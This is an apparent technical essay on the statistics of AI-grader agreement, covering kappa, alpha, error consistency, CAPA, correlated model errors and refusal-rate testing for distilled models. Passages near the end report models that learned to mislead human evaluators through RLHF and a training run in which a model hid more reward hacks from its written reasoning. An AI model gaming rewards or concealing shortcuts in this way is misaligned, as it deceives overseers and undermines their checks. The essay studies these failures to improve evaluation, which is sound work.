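Krippendorff's alpha falls below kappa when people and graders choose the answers at different rates, as they would if people declared ties and graders rarely did. In Norman and colleagues' tables, alpha is lower than kappa for all 21 graders on MT-Bench, by 0.005 to 0.020. It is lower by 0.014 in the invented example. On RewardBench, where every label names a winner, alpha and kappa are identical to three decimal places.

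On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher match rate than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower kappa. These figures imply chance agreement of 77% for Gemini and 65% for Claude, a gap of 12 points. If both match rates covered the same items as the kappas, the gap could be at most 8 points, because two graders that each match the same labels more than 95% of the time must use the answers at nearly the same rates. Both of Gemini's figures would fit if it had declined to choose a winner on about 5% of the items, and the match rate left those out while kappa counted them as errors.

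The gap between match rate and kappa shrinks to about 10 points on RewardBench because the grader made few errors there. The paper attributes the smaller gap to "imbalanced" labels, but the researchers had randomised the order of the answers, so the labels were balanced. With balanced labels, kappa is about twice the match rate minus one, so the gap is roughly the grader's error rate. A match rate and a kappa are comparable only if they come from the same table.

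### Repeatable verdicts that depend on position

Norman and colleagues also asked 17 of the graders for the same verdicts several times. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs, but it also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192. The paper defines position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins when each pair appears in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

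A grader's position bias shows up only when someone reverses the order of the answers. If the order stays the same, a grader that always chooses the first answer will give the same result every time, even though it ignores the answers' content.

The figure of 0.192 is hard to interpret. If Qwen always named a winner, a bias of that size would mean that its verdict depended on the order for at least 38% of pairs. But in the repeatability test, reversing the order changed its verdict on only 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs, so the researchers may have calculated the bias differently from their definition. The share of changed verdicts is easier to understand, and Qwen's is high. On JudgeBench it was 36.7%, compared with about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

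High repeatability may depend on the settings. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most random variation. By contrast, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents graders that give inconsistent ratings from one run to the next.

A fixed answer order can also make a benchmark's agreement scores misleading. RewardBench, as normally loaded, always puts the better answer first, so a grader that always chose the first answer would match every label. Kappa would be zero even for a good grader that made a few mistakes, because the labels never vary. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

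### Safety graders when one verdict dominates

Safety labels are often imbalanced. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 questions about matters such as financial advice and 56 about violence and other overt harms. They translated the questions and replies into five more languages and asked six graders yes-or-no questions about each version. A consistent grader should give the same verdict in every language. The table shows how often four of the graders did so for the advice questions.

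| Grader | "Did it refuse?" Same verdict | Alpha | "Is it safe?" Same verdict | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 | 98.67% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 | 87.25% | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.37% | 0.16 | 80.04% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined | 100% | undefined |

Command-A and Gemini are equally consistent about refusals by percentage agreement, but Command-A's alpha is 0.00 and Gemini's is 0.86. Command-A's figures are consistent with a single "refused" verdict among 1,800, and Gemini's with seven, covering all six versions of one reply and one version of another. If so, the whole difference in alpha comes from one reply in 300, and we can't infer much about either grader from its alpha. On the questions about overt harm, where refusals were common, all six graders had alphas between 0.86 and 0.99, which is much better evidence that they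 can recognise a refusal.

Command-A gave the same safety verdict far more often than Haiku did, but its alpha is much lower because it rarely used one of the answers. Haiku called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The study had no human labels, so it can show that the graders apply different standards, but not which standard people would endorse.

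*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports the opposite skew. An automatic attacker rewrote prompts until a weak model failed, and three graders judged whether each failure was real. Each grader voted "fail" 90% to 97% of the time. Pairs of graders agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts, with kappas from −0.05 to −0.11. The paper gives the sample as 45 prompts, but these percentages fit 30. If the sample was 30, the graders cast seven "pass" votes in total, no two on the same reply, which is too few for the negative kappas to mean much.

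Khandelwal recommends reporting how often the panel split in each category, which was 33% for following instructions and 0% for reasoning. This helps locate the disputed cases, but the 0% isn't evidence that the panel grades reasoning well. The panel failed every reasoning reply, so three graders that always answered "fail" would have produced the same result. Adding some replies known to be correct would test whether the panel can recognize a correct answer.

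Pooling several criteria can hide weak grading in another way. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 messages in the voice of people with psychosis and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people judged the 64 replies on seven yes-or-no criteria and settled their differences by discussion. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a kappa of 0.75 with the agreed labels, close to the 0.80 between the two people.

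The graders' kappas ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across criteria. A majority vote of three graders reached 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion. Encouraging a delusion is a serious failure. One chatbot advised a user who believed that green shadows were cursing them to build a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical".

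A pooled kappa can be high even when a grader has no skill on any single criterion. Suppose people answer "yes" for 58 of 64 replies on one criterion and for 6 of 64 on another. A grader that always answers "yes" on the first and "no" on the second has a kappa of zero on each. But it matches 116 of the 128 labels overall, and its pooled kappa is 0.81, because its answers reflect which criterion usually gets a "yes". The kappa of 0.80 between the two people is also pooled. They had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so even perfect agreement with their labels would not clinically validate a grader.

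### When people disagree with one another

An AI grader can appear to outperform people just because of how researchers combine the people's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three tests of graders in software engineering. In one, six people and GPT-4 scored how well the notes attached to code changes explained the reasons for those changes. On the half of the notes where people's scores differed most, the agreement (alpha) between GPT-4 and the median human score was 0.63, while the agreement among the people was 0.40.

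This comparison is unfair to the people, because a median reduces the effect of individual quirks and so is easier to match than a single person's score. He and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median of the other five, which raised the human figure to 0.57. The remaining gap was not statistically significant. When they instead compared GPT-4 with individual people, it kept a small advantage of 0.07.

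Selecting disputed items causes a second distortion. The researchers choose items because the people's scores clash, which guarantees low human agreement, but they ignore the grader's scores when choosing. In a test with code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led people by 0.43 on disputed items. When He and colleagues put one of the people in the grader's role and used only the other two to decide which items were disputed, that person led by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other, so GPT-4-turbo's lead isn't evidence of superhuman grading.

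The overall result was the same for newer models. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each scored significantly below the human baseline in all nine comparisons over the full sets of items. The models were judging code and its documentation, so the size of the shortfall may differ for safety judgments.

He et al. propose a score that gives disputed items less weight, for researchers who need a single number. The disputed half of the notes on code changes receives only 17% of the weight. This weighting is reasonable for matters of taste, but in a safety test the disputed replies may be the ones on which a developer most needs a reliable grader.

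### When several ratings are reasonable

Sometimes a person would accept more than one rating. When Zheng and colleagues showed people a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. When each item has only one human label, a different verdict that the person would also have accepted counts as a grader error.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that ranking graders by their agreement with human labels can put them in the wrong order. They distinguish a forced choice, where a rater must pick one rating, from a response set, which contains every rating the rater finds reasonable. People and models may have the same response set but pick different ratings from it when forced to choose.

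An invented example with 1,000 online comments shows the effect. When people have to choose, they label the 200 ambiguous comments "not toxic".

| Comments | Reasonable ratings | Grader X finds reasonable | Grader X chooses | Grader Y finds reasonable and chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 100 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic for 80, not toxic for 20 |
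| 200 | Both | Both | Toxic | Not toxic |

On forced choices, Grader X matches people on 80% of comments and Grader Y on 98%, so a developer would pick Y. But if a moderator wants to remove all 300 comments that could reasonably count as toxic, Grader X's response sets identify all of them, while Grader Y's identify 80.

Collecting more forced choices does not solve the problem. If 60% of people choose "toxic" and 40% "not toxic", each person may see only one reasonable answer, or everyone may see both and lean slightly towards "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, forced choices can't reveal which ratings each person considers reasonable unless the instructions fully specify what to do when several ratings fit. Using the full split of votes instead of the majority label therefore does not resolve the ambiguity.

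One study tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first when graders were judged by response sets but seventh when they were judged by forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices, but its decisions about which outputs were toxic were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

One remedy is to ask both people and graders for every rating they consider reasonable. Another is to add a "maybe" option and tell them to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable. Either way, whoever uses the grader can decide how to handle the ambiguous cases. A moderator might remove ambiguous comments, while a researcher estimating how often a model is toxic might count them separately.

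## When a model and its grader make the same mistakes

Developers validate an AI grader against human labels so that it can score outputs nobody else will check. After that, a high score from the grader is often the only evidence that an output is good. The value of that evidence depends on whether the grader detects the graded model's particular mistakes.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 900 right. The grader answers the same questions, also gets 900 right, and approves the model's answer when it matches its own. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 10 questions and choose the same wrong option on about three of those. In the other two rows of the table, they choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong.

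| Overlap of errors | Both right | Same wrong answer | Approved | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 810 | 3 | 813 | 99.6% |
| Half shared | 850 | 50 | 900 | 94.4% |
| All shared | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90.0% |

The approval rate rises from 81% to 100% as more of the errors are shared, although the model is equally accurate in every row. An approved answer is almost certainly right when the errors are unrelated, but no more likely to be right than the model's answers in general when all the errors are shared. A grader and a model distilled from the same teacher could come close to sharing all their errors, since both may have copied the teacher's faults.

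### Error consistency

Two good models are both right on most items anyway, so a measure of shared errors has to allow for accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed one called error consistency. They mark each answer right or wrong and count the items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If two models with accuracies A and B made their errors independently, the expected overlap would be

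expected overlap = A·B + (1 − A)(1 − B)

For two models with 90% accuracy, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, applied to marks of right and wrong instead of to the answers:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Error consistency is 0 for the first row of the table and 1 for the last. For the middle row, the overlap is 850 + 50 questions, or 90%, so error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. Like kappa, it depends on very few items when errors are rare.

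Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image-recognition networks with people on three sets of altered pictures. On all three, errors were more consistent between networks than between people. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on two of the sets: line drawings, and pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another. The networks shared blind spots that people did not have, so a second network would have been a poor check on the first.

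### CAPA

Error consistency has two gaps, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to close. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as agreeing, because both are wrong. The measure also uses only each model's top answer, so it treats a model that is 51% sure of an answer like one that is 99% sure. Their alternative is CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It starts from the probabilities pᵢⱼ and qᵢⱼ that the two models give to answer j on question i:

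observed agreement = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · qᵢⱼ

This is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. The chance term uses P and Q, the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and kᵢ, the number of options for question i:

chance agreement = P·Q + (1 − P)(1 − Q) · (1/n) · Σᵢ 1/(kᵢ − 1)

It describes two unrelated models that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. The last step is the same as for kappa:

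CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, assign 100% probability to every answer they choose, and are both wrong on 100 questions. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%.

| On the 100 questions that both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
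| Always the same wrong option | 80.0% | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| The same wrong option on 33 | 73.3% | 0.375 | 0.23 |
| Never the same wrong option | 70.0% | 0.375 | 0.13 |

Unlike error consistency, CAPA distinguishes the three cases. CAPA stays above zero in the last row because the models fail on the same questions more often than expected by chance (100 questions instead of 40). The two measures are identical when each question has only two options and the models put all their probability on one answer.

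CAPA responds only to patterns in models' mistakes, so it does not measure fidelity. For example, if a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong answers 0.1 on every question, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, which is also 0.52, so CAPA is zero because the two models' mistakes are random draws with no pattern. CAPA also uses a formula to adjust for accuracy, whereas the control student from a second, independent teacher does so by experiment.

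### Higher grades for similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI graders favour models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, choosing ones that make sense without the answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by picking an option and once in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine graders. The graders then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference solution.

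Grades rose with similarity for all nine graders, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble capable graders and also deserve better grades. With accuracy held constant, the partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. Squaring these shows that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in grades that accuracy does not explain.

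In one case, the bias reversed a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

Graders tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them, which Goel and colleagues call "affinity bias", after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. This can happen without any such preference. A grader that would itself give a wrong answer will mark that answer correct, and models that share its errors are the most likely to give it. Excluding the grader's own model from a leaderboard therefore removes only the most obvious case.

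The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Accuracy was measured on multiple-choice answers, but the graders scored free text, so a model that explains itself unusually well could earn higher grades than its measured accuracy would predict. If such models also tend to resemble the graders, part of the partial correlation would reflect real quality. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown correlation, not causation.

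### The same wrong answers from different developers

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a grader from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
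|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. According to the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

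Models from different companies can also make nearly the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

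Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key to grade other models. This made less accurate models look better than they were and more accurate ones look worse. The table shows an invented case with 1,000 questions. The grader gets 800 right and gives the same answer as the other model on 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
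| Truly right | 600 | 900 |
| Right, and the grader agrees | 560 | 780 |
| Wrong in the same way as the grader | 96 | 48 |
| Right according to the grader | 656 | 828 |

The gap between the two models shrinks from 30 percentage points to 17.

### Graders that agree with one another

Developers sometimes have several AI graders score the same output and treat a unanimous verdict as reliable. Two studies from autumn 2026 give reasons to be careful. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary AI graders with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. They thought the different design might lead to different errors.

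The next table shows agreement (quadratic-weighted kappa) among four graders: a decision model called Jev and fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Material | Graders with one another | Graders with human labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
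| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven sets, the graders agreed with one another more than with the labels. This does not prove that they share errors, because errors in the labels can produce the same gap. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, two perfect graders would always agree with each other but match the labels on only 80% of items. On four of the six sets with several raters, the graders matched the labels better than one human rater matched the others, so noisy labels probably explain part of the gap.

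The essays are harder to explain this way, because human raters agreed with one another much more than the graders agreed with them. Human raters put 36.3% of the essay scores in the top two levels, while no grader in the comparison with Jev put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention. The graders' shared severity is not inevitable, since a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, came close to human accuracy on the essays in one of its modes.

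Another test used the 12 verdicts on each set where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label. The other three graders gave the same answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often they gave those answers to other items with the same criterion and label. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Pooling verdicts from such graders therefore has little benefit, and the median of several graders was never significantly more accurate than the best one.

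Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found a similar gap with more carefully checked labels. Three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, diagnosed why school pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The possible labels were five kinds of failure and "not applicable", for cases with too little evidence. Two people labelled the excerpts separately, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' diagnoses.

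| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| One model and the final human labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the models and the final human labels | 0.568 |
| The two people, before discussion | 0.588 |

All three models tended to diagnose a gap in the pupil's understanding of a concept. They gave this diagnosis for 61% of calculation slips, although this figure rests on only six excerpts. They also labelled only 9% to 10% of excerpts "not applicable", while the human labellers used that label for 21%. In one excerpt, a pupil correctly stated two steps of a division before the recording became unclear. The human labellers declined to give a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

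A majority vote did not help, because voting removes only errors that the voters don't share. But the study is small, and the researchers deliberately chose many hard cases. All three models also received the same instructions and 17 worked examples, which may have pushed them towards the same answer.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

These studies count an answer as wrong when it differs from an answer key or a human label. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer, and the study will record a shared mistake.

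Even a few questions with wrong answer keys can produce a trend like those Goel and Kim and their colleagues found. For example, two models whose real mistakes are unrelated might take a test of 1,000 four-option questions, 30 of which have a wrong key.

| Each model's true accuracy | Same answer when both are marked wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.19 |

Better models make fewer real mistakes, so questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong. The models' errors therefore appear to overlap more, even though they have no real mistakes in common. This calculation doesn't show that wrong keys caused the published trends, but those trends are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they first appear.

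Differences in question difficulty can also make models' mistakes overlap. Suppose two models always answer half of the questions correctly, and each gets a random 80% of the other half right. Each model's overall accuracy is 90%. They are both right or both wrong on 84% of questions, compared with the 82% expected by chance at that accuracy, so error consistency is 0.11. Goel and colleagues checked for this effect and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

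Wrong answer keys are a more serious objection than difficulty, because a grader is right to approve a correct answer that the key marks wrong. If a model and its grader both fail a question because it is hard, the grader has still approved a wrong answer. The same distinction applies to the confident errors that Rao and Callison-Burch collected. On the sets with several raters, people had disagreed about 62 of the 72 items, and the graders' shared verdict on those may have been as reasonable as the label. But graders also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

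A wrong answer key affects every company's models, so wrong keys can't easily explain why models from one company share more errors than other models of similar accuracy. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that related models share real mistakes. It is uncertain how much of the growing overlap in errors among unrelated models is real.

### Training against a grader

Overlapping errors matter more when a model learns from another model's judgments, because labels that repeat a model's own mistakes can't correct them. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones already trained on the task. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the smaller model's 79.2%. The larger model gained more when the two models' errors had less in common, even after the researchers controlled for the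 difference in accuracy (a partial correlation of −0.35).

Developers also train models by rewarding outputs that a grader approves. An approved output gets the same reward whether it is good or has a fault the grader missed. In this invented example, a model produces 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 after, and the grader approves every good answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 800 | 880 |
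| Bad answers that the grader rejects | 160 | 0 |
| Bad answers that the grader approves | 40 | 120 |
| Approval rate | 84% | 100% |
| Share of bad answers that the grader misses | 20% | 100% |

Training has eliminated the 160 answers that the grader rejected, replacing half with good answers and half with bad ones that the grader can't detect. The model has improved, but much less than its approval rate suggests, and it now produces three times as many undetected bad answers as before. The grader has not changed. A developer who validated it on the earlier answers would still believe that it catches 80% of bad ones, but match rates with human labels apply only to the kind of output in the validation sample.

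The same problem can also occur with human graders. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is meant to reflect human approval. The models learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with a perfect reward. A question-answering model received it only for correct answers, and a programming model only for programs that passed every test.

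With the perfect reward, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model had no incentive to improve its explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark its answers "unsure". Anyone who judged this training by approval alone would have seen little or no benefit.

### When training changes what the reasoning mentions

Training can also affect a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. The training process had access to the reasoning and put direct pressure on it, and the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them. These shortcuts, also known as reward hacks, are solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

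*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results from the report. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Among all hacks, the share not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the actual number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run became 126 by the end.

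| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking terms fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model used fewer of them even when it mentioned a shortcut.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less. The result does not show that this pressure also caused the 26% rise, since models can learn more shortcuts during training without it.

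This run would have looked like a success if it had been judged only by how often a grader approved the reasoning. A grader that objected to each hacking term would have raised 61% fewer objections by the end, even though shortcuts had become more common. Google detected the increase in shortcuts because it also examined the solutions.

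## How to measure and report fidelity

No single coefficient reveals every failure that high agreement can hide. A developer who wants to replace a teacher with its student needs several counts from different kinds of prompts, and labels that neither model produced. The procedure below has seven steps.

| Step | Failure it catches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the behaviours that must survive, and label prompts without using the teacher or grader | Faults that student and teacher share | Practice in medical testing and in one distillation study |
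| 2. Sample each behaviour separately | Losses too rare to show up in a random sample | Arithmetic |
| 3. Publish the full table of counts for each group | A bad group hidden by a good average | Arithmetic and medical practice |
| 4. Report missed and added refusals with confidence intervals, and kappa only with the prevalence and bias indices | A student that is too compliant or too cautious | Arithmetic and statisticians' advice |
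| 5. Cross student, teacher and independent label | Agreement on wrong behaviour, and corrections mistaken for losses | Arithmetic; its use here is a new proposal |
| 6. Subtract the agreement that a control student reaches | Agreement due only to shared accuracy | Distillation experiments |
| 7. Compare whole responses as well as tokens | Bad responses made of tokens the teacher accepts | Experiments with on-policy distillation |

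The added-refusal rate in step 4 is c / (c + d), the share of the teacher's answers that the student replaces with refusals. Most of the steps have been used before, but this combination is new and untested.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues put the first two steps into practice for their safety classifiers. They scored every model on 6,361 prompts labelled independently of the teacher. If a test prompt also appeared in the training data, they deleted the training copy. Their public test collections contained only harmful prompts, which can't be used to measure false alarms, so they set aside 600 harmless ones, many of which looked like violations.

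### How many prompts a rare behaviour needs

Suppose a teacher refuses 1% of ordinary prompts. A student that never refuses will agree with it on all n random prompts if the teacher refuses none of them, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ. If the student misses half of the refusals, the probability of seeing no miss is 0.995ⁿ.

| Random prompts | No miss seen, student never refuses | No miss seen, student misses half |
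|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the same calculation for tests that look for harmful replies. If a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding none below 5%. If the rate is 0.1%, it needs almost 3,000. None of the eight test collections Kaur examined has that many.

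It is more efficient to collect prompts that the teacher refuses and run the student on those. If the student misses none of m such prompts, the 95% upper bound on its missed-refusal rate is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

With 300 prompts and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. It rises to 1.6% with one miss and 2.6% with three. If the teacher refuses 1% of ordinary prompts, finding 300 that it refuses takes about 30,000 prompts. But only the teacher has to respond to them all, and a refusal detector can do most of the sorting.

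The bound assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts consist of 12 templates with 25 variants each, a student that fails on one variant will probably fail on others from the same template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the 300 prompts equivalent to about 88 independent ones, which raises the bound above 3%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering to calculate the final interval.

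Repeated replies to one prompt don't count as separate prompts, but they make the verdict on that prompt more reliable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 replies for only 92.5% of prompts. Three replies raised this to 95%. The teacher should also answer each prompt more than once, because its agreement with itself shows how well a perfect copy would do.

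A report has to state whether it counts prompts or replies. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful reply to 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate how often a user would have received a harmful reply.

### A worked example

Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts are harmful requests, 4% are harmless questions that contain alarming words, and 95% are plainly harmless. People sort prompts into these groups without seeing either model's reply, and the developer tests a teacher and Student E on 1,000 prompts from each group.

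| Group | Both refuse | Only teacher refuses | Only student refuses | Both answer | Kappa | Prevalence index | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 850 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Harmless but alarming | 100 | 20 | 60 | 820 | 0.67 | −0.72 | −0.04 |
| Plainly harmless | 1 | 0 | 1 | 998 | 0.67 | −0.997 | −0.001 |

The three kappas are similar, but the student's problems differ. On harmful requests, it misses 50 of the teacher's 900 refusals, or 5.6% (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 7.2%). On alarming but harmless questions, it refuses 60 of the 880 that the teacher answers, or 6.8% (5.3% to 8.7%). The student is therefore more compliant than its teacher on harmful requests and more cautious on harmless questions that sound alarming, so the bias index changes sign between the two groups. In the last group, kappa depends on two prompts, which is a risk when the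 prevalence index is so close to −1. Shankar and Bangdiwala trace the advice to report both indices beside kappa to Byrt and his colleagues, and note that researchers often don't follow it.

These counts don't describe ordinary use, because the developer tested far more harmful and alarming prompts than users send. To correct this, multiply each cell by the group's share of ordinary traffic:

cell per 100,000 prompts = 100,000 × Σ (group's share of traffic × cell's share of the group)

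For example, plainly harmless prompts make up 95,000 of every 100,000 prompts, so each of the 1,000 harmless prompts tested represents 95. The next table gives the weighted totals separately for prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that it should answer.

| Per 100,000 ordinary prompts | Both refuse | Only teacher refuses | Only student refuses | Both answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 850 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
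| Should answer | 495 | 80 | 335 | 98,090 |
| All | 1,345 | 130 | 345 | 98,180 |

Raw agreement is 99.5%. The models are both right on 98.9% of prompts and both wrong on 0.6%. The missed-refusal rate is 130 / 1,475, or 8.8%, but only 50 of the 130 missed refusals are harmful requests. The other 80 are harmless questions that the teacher should have answered. A larger problem is the 90 harmful requests that both models answer. A comparison of student and teacher provides only the bottom row, which combines these 90 with 98,090 correct answers.

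The pooled kappa in the bottom row is 0.85, higher than in any of the three groups. Pooling inflates it because both models refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones. Pooling can also inflate kappa for graders scored on several criteria.

The added-refusal rate is 0.35% in ordinary use, but it would be 3.6% if all 3,000 test prompts counted equally. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) warns about this kind of difference. To check its graders on both strong and weak answers, it drew equal numbers of answers from nine models and spread them over the range of scores. It notes that the agreement figures therefore apply to that sample, not to the benchmark as a whole.

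Weighting also magnifies sampling error. The student refuses only one plainly harmless prompt that the teacher answers, but that prompt accounts for 95 of the 345 added refusals in the weighted table. The 95% confidence interval for one event in 1,000 is 0.003% to 0.56%, so the true value of that 95 could be from 2 to about 530. Testing many more plainly harmless prompts would narrow this range, and they are also the cheapest prompts to collect and label.

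Now suppose the developer trains a control student from a different teacher. On the 1,000 harmful requests, the control refuses 846 of the 900 that the first teacher refuses and answers 60 of the 100 that the first teacher answers. Its agreement with the first teacher is 90.6%, compared with 94.0% for Student E. Of Student E's 34 additional matches, 30 are requests that both it and its teacher answer. Student E therefore learned mostly failures from this particular teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in real student models.

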